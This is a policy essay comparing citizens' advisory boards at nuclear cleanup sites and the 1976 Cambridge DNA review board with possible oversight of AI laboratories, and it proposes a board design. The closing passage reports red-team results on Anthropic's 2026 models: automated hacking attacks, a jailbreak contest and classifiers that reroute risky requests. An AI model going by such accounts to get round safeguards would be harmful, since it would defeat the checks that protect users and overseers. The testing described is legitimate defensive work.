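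### Why disclosure comes first

The second study covered seven sites, including Fernald, which the first had not covered. Bradbury and colleagues visited them between January and June 2002 and interviewed 17 to 21 people at each. They assessed public participation on four points: whether people could get their concerns onto the agenda, whether they could follow and influence decisions, whether officials treated them with respect, and whether anyone could hold the department to its promises. The researchers had developed this scheme while studying communities near the Army's chemical weapons stockpiles.

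They found that all four depended on open disclosure. Residents can't raise a problem they have never heard of, or influence a choice if they learn the options too late. Without data, they can't check whether a cleanup went as planned. Sharing information also showed residents respect.

Paducah's board had existed for about four years when, in 2000, news reports revealed contamination that the department had not disclosed. Many members said the revelations made them more aware of their duty to represent the community, and the board became more active. Relations improved under a new site manager, and members felt he told them what he could. Two years later headquarters forbade site staff to give the board or the regulators information about a major review of the cleanup programme, and members saw how quickly the department could reverse the improvement.

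Boards needed disclosure, but it was not enough to make them effective. Most people interviewed rated the department's public reading rooms poorly because the documents were too numerous and too technical for an ordinary reader. Members relied more on papers prepared for their meetings and on questioning officials in person. Most agreed that a newcomer needed about a year of regular, hard work to master the subject. Nevada's board had a technical adviser who helped members pick out the important issues and also ran workshops for other residents.

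The study also repeated a warning that the department could withdraw any programme it sponsored alone. The risk was widespread because the department was the main sponsor at five of the seven sites. Washington State and Oregon ran their own programmes on Hanford. At Oak Ridge, a separate Local Oversight Committee operated under an agreement between the department and Tennessee, though the department paid for it.

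The study relied heavily on people who were already involved, which is an important weakness. Many interviewees were current or former board members, and no member said the department was ignoring the board's advice. Yet when Sager and Zakaras later coded the department's replies at Hanford, they found it had not addressed 30 per cent of the recommendations in their sample. Members may notice the replies they get more than the points those replies leave out.

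### What "implemented" means

The department's own figures are much more favourable. The Department of Energy's *With Over 2,000 Recommendations, EM Advisory Boards Are Integral to Cleanup* (2023) reports that the site boards had made 1,782 recommendations by the end of September 2023. The department said it had fully implemented 67 per cent of them and partly implemented another 17 per cent, which leaves about 285 that it had not implemented even in part.

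These figures probably overstate the boards' influence by a wide margin. As at Hanford, some of the advice may have asked for what the department was already doing. The figures also weight every recommendation equally, so a request for a clearer map counts as much as a request to change a cleanup standard. The department itself judged which recommendations had been "implemented" and did not define the term in its announcement.

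It is also unclear what the department counts as one recommendation. Sager and Zakaras found 395 separate recommendations in five years of Hanford's letters, but the department counts only 1,782 for all the boards over about three decades. This suggests that it often counts a whole letter as one recommendation. If so, it could list a letter as partly implemented after accepting a single minor point.

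Adler (2013), in *US DOE Perspectives on Advisory Board Effectiveness*, reported that the Oak Ridge board made 43 recommendations in five years. The Department of Energy accepted 38, partly accepted four and rejected one. Adler worked for the department at Oak Ridge and chose examples to show the board's importance, but some of them show that an acceptance can mean little.

For example, the whole 34,000-acre reservation was on the Superfund list, although only about 10 per cent of the land was contaminated. After reviewing a 2009 paper on how to document which areas were clean, the board recommended officially distinguishing them from the contaminated land, partly to improve the area's image. The department replied that it had already started. The board also asked for a proper home for about 275 recorded interviews with local people, and the department quickly agreed. The collection is worth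 having, but it matters far less than the reservation's landfill for radioactive waste, which can hold 2.2 million cubic yards (1.7 million cubic metres) and on which the board made 12 recommendations.

Adler attributes the 88 per cent acceptance rate to a good working relationship and to members' understanding of the department's financial and legal limits. This is plausible, but while members who know what the department can afford will make more realistic requests, they may also stop asking for things it does not want to do. The high rate could therefore reflect an influential board, a captured one or something in between.

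A high implementation rate does not protect an advisory body from closure either. The department's 2023 announcement also said it had fully or partly implemented 96 per cent of the 237 recommendations from its national panel of cleanup experts, but it let that panel lapse just over two years later.

### Oak Ridge and the future of the land

A better example of the Oak Ridge board's influence comes from its early years. In 1997 it set up the End Use Working Group to consider future uses for the contaminated parts of the reservation. Board members, department officials and other residents took part. People could join because the subject interested them, without committing to years on the board, and other boards later copied this arrangement. The group sent its conclusions to the full board, which could amend them before adopting them as formal advice.

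The department came to plan for unrestricted use of some land, recreation or controlled industry on other land, and continued controls on access to the rest. Adler calls the group's recommendations "a fundamental input" to the legal decisions that then set cleanup requirements across the reservation. By 2013, none of the major decisions there had gone against the majority view on the board.

The group also found a problem that went beyond its original question. If the department left contamination in the ground, someone would have to look after the land, in some places forever. Residents produced a two-volume report on this long-term stewardship in 1998 and 1999, and other weapons sites consulted it for their own planning.

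As at Fernald, residents influenced many later technical decisions by answering a limited question about land use. The project is weaker evidence that citizens can overcome an agency's resistance, since Adler does not identify a decision that the department would otherwise have made differently. Restricting the use of some land also generally makes a cleanup cheaper, so the department had reason to welcome the result. People who volunteer for such a group may also share a point of view, though the full board's review was some protection against this bias.

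Adler concluded that the board's advice was far more useful on broad questions than on technical matters or the management of individual projects. This fits the laboratory's warning about technical panels, but it also suits an official whose technical work a board might criticise. At Rocky Flats, citizens won their largest concession by challenging a technical calculation, which they could do because they had hired specialists.

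### What the stronger boards had in common

Boards generally had more influence when they took up an issue before officials had settled on an answer. The Fernald and Oak Ridge boards both considered land use before the main cleanup decisions, and at Hanford people thought early committee discussions achieved more than formal letters. Rocky Flats is a partial exception, because the agencies had already adopted the 651 standard, though only as an interim level, when citizens forced a review. Early warnings don't guarantee success, as the Alaskan council's two decades of concern about the Valdez liner show.

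A bounded question also helped, because it gave volunteers a realistic amount to learn and made it easier to see whether the agency had followed their advice. The first Los Alamos board, by contrast, never agreed on its purpose. But an agency that decides what the question covers can leave out what it least wants to discuss, as the department did with the dose limits at Rocky Flats.

The evidence that regulators with legal force helped boards is probably the strongest, because it comes from weak boards as well as effective ones. Fernald, Rocky Flats and Hanford all had regulators who could enforce cleanup terms. Los Alamos had no agreement with deadlines and penalties. In Nevada, EPA did not regulate the department's work, the state regulators took little part in the board's activities, and members doubted that they had much effect on important decisions. The members persuaded the department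 to have outsiders review its groundwater model, but many told Bradbury and colleagues that the department had significantly changed their specifications for the review without consulting them.

Regulators do not seem to need a close relationship with the board. At Oak Ridge, most people interviewed thought the regulators were not fully engaged with the board or powerful in moving its issues forward, but a 1992 cleanup agreement still bound the Department of Energy. The attorneys general played a similar role at OpenAI.

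How much outside expertise a board needs depends on the question. Oak Ridge's members could discuss future land use with help from site staff and retired workers, because the answer depended largely on what residents wanted. Relying on such help would not have worked for the soil standard at Rocky Flats or the safety complaints at Valdez.

Fewer comparisons support the case for seats that the agency does not fill. The Alaskan council is the clearest example in its favour, and Los Alamos and Google's council are the clearest warnings. But the department also formally approved the members at Fernald, Oak Ridge and Hanford. Those boards differed because somebody else drew up the list of candidates, an arrangement that lasts only while the department respects it.

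Delays in appointing members have also occurred outside the Energy Department. *Chilling Collaboration* (Beierle and Long, 1999) describes an advisory committee on the forests of Washington and Oregon that Congress authorised in 1990. The Forest Service did not approve the committee's members until 1995, and the committee could not give formal advice before then.

Staying outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act avoids some of this control but makes it harder for a board to give collective advice. The Defense Department has used about 200 unchartered boards at its bases, and it asks members for individual advice to keep the boards outside the Act. One employee told Beierle and Long that the department could listen if everyone happened to say the same thing, but could not try to build a consensus. At Hanford, the advice was hard to dismiss because opponents had agreed on it.

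These five regularities rest on a small number of cases that are not independent. The laboratory's two studies covered ten site boards, six of them twice. All ten advised the same department under a shared charter, which let the department count them as a single committee after a 1993 presidential order to cut the number of such committees. The best-documented boards also tend to be those with a well-known success or dispute, so boards that achieved nothing and drew little attention are probably under-represented.

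The favourable conditions also tended to occur together. Fernald had all five to some degree and Los Alamos had few of them, so the comparison can't show which were essential or whether three would be enough. These patterns are a reasonable guide to designing a new board, but not a basis for predicting how well it would work.

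## How an AI laboratory differs from a cleanup site

The evidence on citizens' boards comes mostly from nuclear sites and one oil terminal. An AI laboratory differs from these places in five ways, each of which gives a reason to doubt that a citizens' board could work there. The people at risk live everywhere, a private company holds the evidence, experts dispute the hazard, the technology changes quickly, and few regulators can enforce a board's advice.

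### A public without a boundary

Site boards draw most of their members from nearby counties, where the contamination is. A frontier model has users in most countries, and a dangerous one could harm people who have never used it. Twenty members could not represent all of them, and any way of choosing members would look arbitrary to those left out. An American board would also exclude most of the people at risk. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) expect a similar problem for a body of experts, because allied governments would be reluctant to let an industry-funded American organisation set international standards.

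A board can protect people who have no seat on it. If members persuade a company to fix a weak safeguard, users in Brazil benefit as much as users in California. In 1976, when Harvard planned a genetics laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, its biologists pointed out that the risks could extend beyond the city. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) quotes the chair of Harvard's biohazards committee asking, "Why talk just about Cambridge?" If an organism escaped, he said, "we might as well be talking about the world". The city reviewed the laboratory anyway, and its review left nobody outside Cambridge less protected.

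The lack of a boundary is therefore a serious problem for a board that claims to speak for the public, but less so for one that claims only to check a company's work. Giving seats to organisations would make the choice of members easier to defend, because unions, hospitals and consumer groups face different risks from AI and already have ways of picking a delegate.

### Trade secrets and spies

The Energy Department kept secrets too, but the site boards mainly needed data on soil and water, which had no commercial value. An AI company's safety evidence can reveal how it builds its models.

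METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates how much a company may withhold. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusually close access so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what they hid.

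A company that withholds this much from the readers of a specialist report is unlikely to give the same material to a board of volunteers. Sharing it would also create a security problem. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading company's models would become "one of the world's highest-value espionage targets". A board at one company would hold less, but its members would probably be easier to hack or bribe than trained security staff.

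METR's terms with Anthropic suggest how a board could work without seeing confidential material. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Board members can decide whether a risk is acceptable without seeing a training method, as long as an expert who answers to them has seen it and can tell them how much the company's public account leaves out. The citizens' panel at Rocky Flats relied on hired specialists in much the same way.

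Someone other than the company would also have to judge the redactions. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposed federal law, Khan (2026) calls the exceptions for security, trade secrets and proprietary information "broad enough to absorb almost anything". Khan suggests that companies file an unredacted version with a regulator and that the law name someone to settle disputes. Nguyen and colleagues would divide findings into public ratings, confidential results for the company and classified details. Both ideas seem sensible because managers at the weapons sites misused secrecy.

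### A hazard that experts dispute

Scientists can measure plutonium in soil and broadly agree on what it does to the body, but the gravest risks from AI lie mostly in systems that nobody has built yet. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Even with close access, METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence in the October assessment.

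Laypeople have reason to take part in an argument that specialists cannot settle. Someone still has to decide how much risk to accept while the specialists argue, and those who want to do the research have a stake in that decision. Cambridge's city manager reasoned along these lines in 1976, and the panel he set up is probably the best historical test of whether ordinary residents can review a new and disputed technology.

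### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

Recombinant DNA research combines genetic material from different sources. In 1974 many molecular biologists were worried enough to postpone some experiments voluntarily. The following year they met at Asilomar, California, to discuss the conditions under which the work could go ahead. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds much of American medical research, then issued guidelines that ranked laboratories by how well they contained organisms, from P1 to P4, the most secure. Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory, and several of its own biology professors objected.

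Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had been quarrelling with Harvard for years. He called a public hearing for 23 June 1976, the day the NIH guidelines came out. In the recording presented in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he tells the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room did not understand their abbreviations. After a second hearing in July, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board, and it later extended the moratorium.

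Sullivan explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people wanted a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he thought the supporters and opponents would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a panel of scientists. He replied that scientists had started the dispute, and that it would be hard to find knowledgeable ones "who did not have preconceived views on the subject". He therefore approached residents from different occupations and parts of the city.

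*Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* (Cramer) lists the people appointed to the board: the city's health commissioner, a former mayor who ran a business, a former councillor, a nun who worked for a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a member of a neighbourhood committee, and Sheldon Krimsky, a policy scholar at Tufts University. By the time the board reported, it had eight members and was chaired by the former mayor, Daniel Hayes. None of them had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day (2026), though several knew a good deal about medicine.

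The board's one task was to decide whether P3 research could harm public health in Cambridge. It could hire scientific consultants, with Sullivan's approval, and ask for laboratory plans and for reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and MIT. Members met twice a week for about four months. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

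In January 1977 the board reported unanimously that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additional precautions. Most importantly, every P3 experiment had to use EK2 bacteria, which rarely survive outside a laboratory. Institutions also had to train their staff, test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to detect any organisms surviving in laboratory workers. Each university's biohazards committee needed at least one community member with no ties to the university.

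Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praised the board, as did his colleague Matthew Meselson, who disagreed with Wald about the research. Meselson's one reservation was that the rule on bacteria was strict enough for P4 experiments. Hayes answered that it added a precaution "at not much trouble to the researcher".

The council passed the recommendations into law on 7 February by nine votes to none. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* describes how Vellucci first proposed a complete ban, then voted with the others when it failed. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) prohibited any experiment that needed more than P3 containment with EK2 bacteria. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories. The ordinance also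 created a permanent Cambridge Biohazards Committee to review proposals, visit laboratories and set up a way for staff to report violations.

### How far the Cambridge precedent reaches

The board is good evidence that laypeople can learn enough about a disputed technology to make sensible rules for it, though its members did not have to invent those rules themselves. Hayes said the extra precautions came from other groups' reports, and the rule on bacteria came from a University of Michigan study. The residents compared what the experts proposed and decided how cautious to be. The board also thought its mixed membership had helped, because nobody on it worried that the universities would lose grants or researchers if the city banned the work. People who work for an AI company, or hope to, would find it harder to ignore such losses.

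The extra rules had some effect. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning virologist at MIT, complained that the ordinance stopped him from doing research that NIH allowed. A sceptic could still argue that the board ended up close to the position most scientists already held.

The board's narrow question made its job manageable but left out an important danger. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked in the field at the time, told the Crimson that people had debated almost entirely about accidents and had ignored deliberate misuse, such as bioterrorism. Misuse is one of the main risks of a frontier model, so a board at an AI company would need a wider question, and its members would probably find it harder to agree.

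The Cambridge board also had strong legal power behind it. The council had stopped the disputed experiments while the board studied them, and it could have banned them permanently under its public health authority. In a mid-1980s case about toxic chemicals, the state's highest court confirmed that local health rules could be stricter than federal law. A city would have trouble using this authority against an AI model, which can run on computers anywhere.

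Companies can also move. During the debate over the ordinance, one councillor warned that if scientists could not work in their laboratories, they would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. In California, the biotechnology firms Genentech and Cetus chose locations where they expected fewer rules. Scheffler found that Biogen, which was looking for a site for its first US laboratory in 1980, chose Cambridge instead. Its scientists wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and its managers preferred the city's strict but settled rules to the uncertainty in neighbouring towns. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but not an annual public review of its permit, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on the site. In 1981 the council passed a revised ordinance that replaced the annual review with an annual inspection.

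An AI developer might likewise accept a board with predictable powers more readily than one that could reopen any decision. But Biogen's competitors in Cambridge had to follow the same ordinance, while a board at a single AI company could not bind that company's rivals. Managers would be tempted to blame the board whenever the company fell behind.

Cambridge's arrangement nearly disappeared within a few years. In 1978 the city accidentally repealed its own rules, and by 1979 the biohazards committee had lost too many members to act. It revived mainly because Biogen needed an answer, and it has lasted well since then. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993) requires permit holders to pay for the committee's staff and consultants and to report a hazardous release within 24 hours. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits from the city.

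### A hundredfold change in one term

Members of the site boards serve two-year terms, which suits a cleanup that may take another sixty years. AI changes much faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured progress for METR by the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. On METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

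Public models can now complete some tasks that would take a person 27 hours. If task length kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow roughly a hundredfold during a member's first two-year term, to about 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work.

The same arithmetic applied to the pace of the site boards shows how much could change between one step and the next.

| Period | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
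|---|---|---|---|
| Between full Hanford meetings, at four a year | 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| Hanford's 2025 advice on the 324 Building to the agencies' reply | 4.3 | 1.2 | 2.3 times |
| The same advice to the final decision | 10 | 2.8 | 7 times |
| A new member's first year of learning | 12 | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Hanford's first beryllium letters to the department's detailed reply | 19.5 | 5.4 | 43 times |
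| One two-year term | 24 | 6.7 | 100 times |

These figures depend on the accuracy of the trend estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under different assumptions, although the task lengths were much less certain. If the same margin applies to the 3.6-month doubling time, growth over one term would be between 67-fold and 170-fold.

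Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects more fundamentally that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Naam calculates that, at a success rate of 80 per cent, estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times as long as the tasks OpenAI's models managed inside the company, and 41 times as long for Google. OpenAI's internal figure also grew more slowly than the METR trend implied. This may well be right, but it only partly reduces the problem of a slow board. Even if the doubling time for real work were three times as long, task length would still grow nearly fivefold in a term.

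Longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous, so a board's knowledge would not go out of date a hundred times over. Members would have to relearn what the models can do, but many of the questions they should ask would stay the same, such as who can stop a release, what evidence the company needs before a release, and what happened after the last incident. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that regulators should focus on companies instead of individual models, because companies last while their models change almost weekly. A board attached to a company would have the same advantage.

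A citizen board at an AI company would be too slow if it waited to comment on each model. Under one proposal, companies would submit their models to outside testers up to 30 days before release, whereas the Energy Department's target for answering a site board is 90 days. The Cambridge board could take four months because the council had paused the research. Its rules then applied to all later P3 experiments, so it did not have to meet again for each one. Without a similar pause, a board at an AI company would need to agree on its conditions before a model was ready.

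### The laws a board could use

Site boards did better where regulators could enforce the terms of a cleanup. AI developers in the United States face fewer regulators, but three states have passed laws on frontier AI. *New York RAISE Act*, from the trade publication The Paypers (2026), and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describe the laws' main terms.

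| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

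The New York duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A safety framework is a company's own account of how it tests for severe risks and what it will do about them.

None of the duties in the table gives citizens a seat anywhere, but a board could use them to compare what a company did with what it had promised in its framework, and to ask the auditors why they were satisfied. Members could also ask whether the framework was good enough, which an audit may never examine. Khan makes this criticism of the audits in OpenAI's federal proposal, which would test whether a company had followed its own framework, so a company with a weak one could pass.

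Whistleblower protection could be equally useful, since employees' complaints led to the Alaskan council's clearest recent success. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes protecting employees who report severe risks to company leaders, regulators or "other appropriate authorities". A citizens' board might not count as an appropriate authority unless the law named it.

These laws are weaker than a cleanup agreement with enforceable dates. A state can fine a company for failing to publish or report, but that fine doesn't require the company to fix what a board has criticised.

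### Federal proposals for outside testing

Federal law could strengthen this system or replace it. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, test the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The company would have to publish the findings and its response to them. The site boards have been owed a similar response, but only under departmental policy. Congress could fairly easily extend the proposed requirement to a citizens' board.

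OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that this could leave a gap, because Congress can cancel state laws at once but CAISI would need years to develop its tests. During that time, a board could cite fewer legal duties than it can now.

Eight days later, Anthropic published a different plan, modelled on aviation safety, that would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests. A government with that power would be a much stronger ally for a board. The White House's executive order that month relied on voluntary testing.

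The public has had little chance to take part in any of this. In May, the non-profit research institute Data & Society complained in *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* that a proposed federal working group reportedly included only government and industry. It wanted labour, consumer groups, independent researchers and affected communities included as well.

### Standards bodies, private certifiers and a council chosen by lot

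Several rival proposals would leave most of the work to experts. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the federally supervised self-regulator for brokers. The body would test models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities in the 30 days before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but would later have to do so to release models in the United States.

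Such a body would understand the evidence far better than a citizens' board. Its weakness is a lack of independence, since the companies would probably pay for it and employ most of the people qualified to run it. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with the credit-rating agencies, which took money from the firms whose products they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's rules require public governors to outnumber those from industry, but critics worry that the public governors acquire conflicts of interest over time. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore use only money from outside the industry to fund the writing of safety standards, and would reserve seats for public interest organisations. They would also tie the funding that companies provide to guaranteed access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that a company could not quietly withdraw its money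 or its access.

Ball prefers a competitive system in which the government would license several private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer that chose to join would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. This gives companies a strong reason to take part, but the system might also tempt them to look for the most lenient certifier, a danger Ball recognises and tries to guard against. Laypeople would also lose some of their ability to sue, which is one of the few ways an injured person can force a company to disclose evidence.

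*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) makes the proposal that gives citizens the most power. A representative council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would take a three-month course on AI and then serve for two years. It would choose three constitutions for AI models, like the one Anthropic uses for Claude, from candidates submitted by companies, researchers and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. CAISI could reconvene the council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate.

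Choosing members by lot would stop companies and officials from packing the council, and the link to federal contracts would give its choices force. But government and industry experts would write the course, so they could influence members before the first vote. The council would also choose principles without checking whether a company's models followed them, and it would have no say in whether a particular model was safe to release. A citizens' board at a company could do both if it had access to the evidence, so the two bodies would complement each other.

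It is unclear whether anyone has proposed an AI oversight body modelled on the site boards. Frazier, OpenAI, and Nguyen and colleagues do not mention these boards. Frazier instead discusses Meta's Oversight Board as a disappointing precedent, and Hassabis took his model from finance.

### Data centres on Energy Department land

The site boards may nevertheless have dealings with the AI industry soon, because the Energy Department wants to put data centres on its former weapons sites. In July 2026 it announced a project at Paducah, the former uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky. The project will reportedly cost $100 billion (Tamborrino, 2026, *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*), and the plans include a gas complex (ABC News, 2026, *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center*). The department predicts about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent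 ones (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*).

The same month, the department chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a data centre at Savannah River with two gigawatts of its own generating capacity, as World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reports. Oak Ridge is a lower priority for now. The department promoted two sites there in October 2025 but had turned its attention to Kentucky and Ohio by August 2026, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

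Paducah, Savannah River and Oak Ridge all have site boards, but there is no clear evidence that any has given formal advice on these projects. The October 2026 letter supporting the reuse of federal assets might be relevant, but the Department of Energy's listing does not specify the board or the assets.

The boards would be well suited to advise on a data centre, because their charter covers future land use and the centre's neighbours are easy to identify. Those neighbours may care about its noise, its demand for water and electricity, whether construction will disturb old contamination, and who gets the jobs. At Savannah River, however, the lease belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that looks after nuclear weapons. The site board reports to the Office of Environmental Management, so officials could tell it that the project is outside its scope.

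Model safety is a separate matter. People in Paducah would live with the building, but a dangerous model trained there would threaten them no more than anyone else, and they could learn little about it from touring the site. A board responsible for both subjects might also be lenient about a company's models to protect 600 local jobs. OpenAI's federal proposal would make a similar legal distinction by leaving states in control of electricity and environmental policy but removing their power over frontier safety. Residents who objected to a data centre could still ask their state for help, but a board that objected to a model would have to rely on the federal government.

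## A design for a citizens' board at an AI laboratory, tested on a 2026 release

The citizens' board described here illustrates one of many possible designs for an AI company, and it combines arrangements that worked elsewhere. Anthropic is a convenient company to test it on because there are dated documents from its releases in the first half of 2026.

### Legal basis and scope

The board would be an independent non-profit with a contract, like the Alaskan council's, that guarantees it money, access and replies for as long as the company trains frontier models. The company could still let the contract lapse, so a state law should require each large developer to fund a board of state appointees unless the developer already has a contract with a board that meets certain conditions. The Oil Pollution Act protects the Alaskan council in much the same way. Until a state passed such a law, the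 company could put several years' funding into an irrevocable trust, as Meta did.

The board would advise on releasing models, widening access to them, and changing the company's safety policy. This remit is narrow enough for volunteers to learn, but it covers deliberate misuse, which the Cambridge board's question left out. The members, not the company, would set the agenda.

### Who would sit on it

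The board would have 21 members, about as many as a site board or the Alaskan council. Twelve would hold organisational seats. Hospitals, water utilities, unions, teachers, consumer groups and the volunteers who maintain open-source software would be reasonable choices because they would suffer much of the harm if a model helped attackers. Each organisation would pick its own delegate and could replace them at any time.

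An independent body would fill the other nine seats by lot from the general public, excluding anyone who works or has investments in the AI industry. These members would resemble the Cambridge residents, who had no grants or laboratory posts to lose. They would serve staggered three-year terms, since newcomers to the site boards needed about a year to learn the subject. The draw would also select nine reserves to fill vacancies.

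The company would appoint no members. It could object to a member over a conflict of interest or a security risk, but only in writing within 14 days, and an arbitrator would rule on the objection. If the company missed the deadline, the member would take the seat, so delay could not leave seats empty as it did at Hanford. Two-thirds of the board could expel any member for a listed offence such as leaking secrets. Otherwise, only a delegate's own organisation could remove that delegate.

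Members would try to reach consensus. If they failed to by the deadline, they would vote and print any dissent in full, as Fernald's board did. This seems better than avoiding the question when a decision is only weeks away.

### Experts, secrets and deadlines

The board would employ eight people, four of them technical specialists. It would also have money to hire outside testers and would write the testers' questions itself. The contract would bar the company from ruling out a subject the way the Energy Department ruled out discussing the dose limits at Rocky Flats.

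Access to confidential material would have three grades:

- Anyone could read the board's advice, the company's replies and the minutes.
- Members who had signed a confidentiality agreement could read test results, incident reports and release plans on the company's premises.
- Up to four experts who answer to the board could see everything relevant, including training methods and details of attacks. They would tell members whether the withheld material changed the conclusion, much as METR did for readers of its Anthropic assessment.

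If the company found a dangerous new ability in a model, it would have to tell the board within a week. It would also give the board's testers the model and its safeguards 30 days before a general release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to give the US government new models 30 days before release too, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

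The company would answer each recommendation separately, with reasons, within ten days. It could not release the model until it had replied, though the reply could be a refusal. This is much less than a veto, but it would stop the company from leaving advice unanswered, as the Energy Department often did at Hanford. Urgent security fixes would be exempt. The board would publish the advice and the reply together, and an outside referee would settle disputes over what to black out.

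### What it would cost

The eight site boards cost $2.9 million a year in total, or about $360,000 each. The proposed board would cost far more, mostly because of the experts.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Members' pay | 21 people at $20,000 | $420,000 |
| General staff | 4 people at $140,000 | $560,000 |
| Technical staff | 4 people at $400,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Outside testers | 4 projects at $500,000 | $2,000,000 |
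| Meetings, travel, secure rooms, lawyers | Lump sum | $700,000 |
| Total | | $5,280,000 |

The figure for general staff is close to what the Alaskan council spends per employee. The costs of technical staff and testers are guesses, and if both were twice as high, the total would be about $8.9 million. On the lower estimate, the board would cost about a fifth more than Alyeska's yearly payment of $4.37 million and nearly 15 times as much as an average site board. The technical staff and testers alone would cost $3.6 million, as much as ten site boards.

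Paying members departs from both models. It would cost less than one outside testing project, and without it the members drawn by lot would mostly be people who could afford to serve unpaid. The whole board would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold in New York's RAISE Act, about 1 per cent of that revenue.

### Fact: what Anthropic knew and decided

Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview inside the company on 24 February 2026. It was worried enough about the model to hold a 24-hour review first, which it had never done before. According to the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), tests showed that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own.

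The public found out about the model by accident on 26 March. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in an unsecured data store. In the draft, Anthropic warned of coming models that could exploit flaws faster than defenders could fix them, and described a plan to give defenders a head start.

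On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos and limited it to partners that maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The company's safety policy did not require this restriction. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's plan to try new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model and eventually offer models as capable as Mythos to everyone. Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April with safeguards against hacking, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic would use data on how well they worked to build guardrails for Mythos.

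Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a new model of the same class, on 9 June, 63 days after the restriction. It also gave trusted partners Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards removed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release. Fable's main new safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic said in its launch post that it had set the classifiers to block some harmless requests too, so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly".

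The evidence for these safeguards was good but incomplete. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that an automated attacker got Fable to complete 5 per cent of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 73 per cent for Opus 4.7. In a public contest, about 100,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks most forbidden tasks. But the contestants attacked similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 and could not use highly automated methods.

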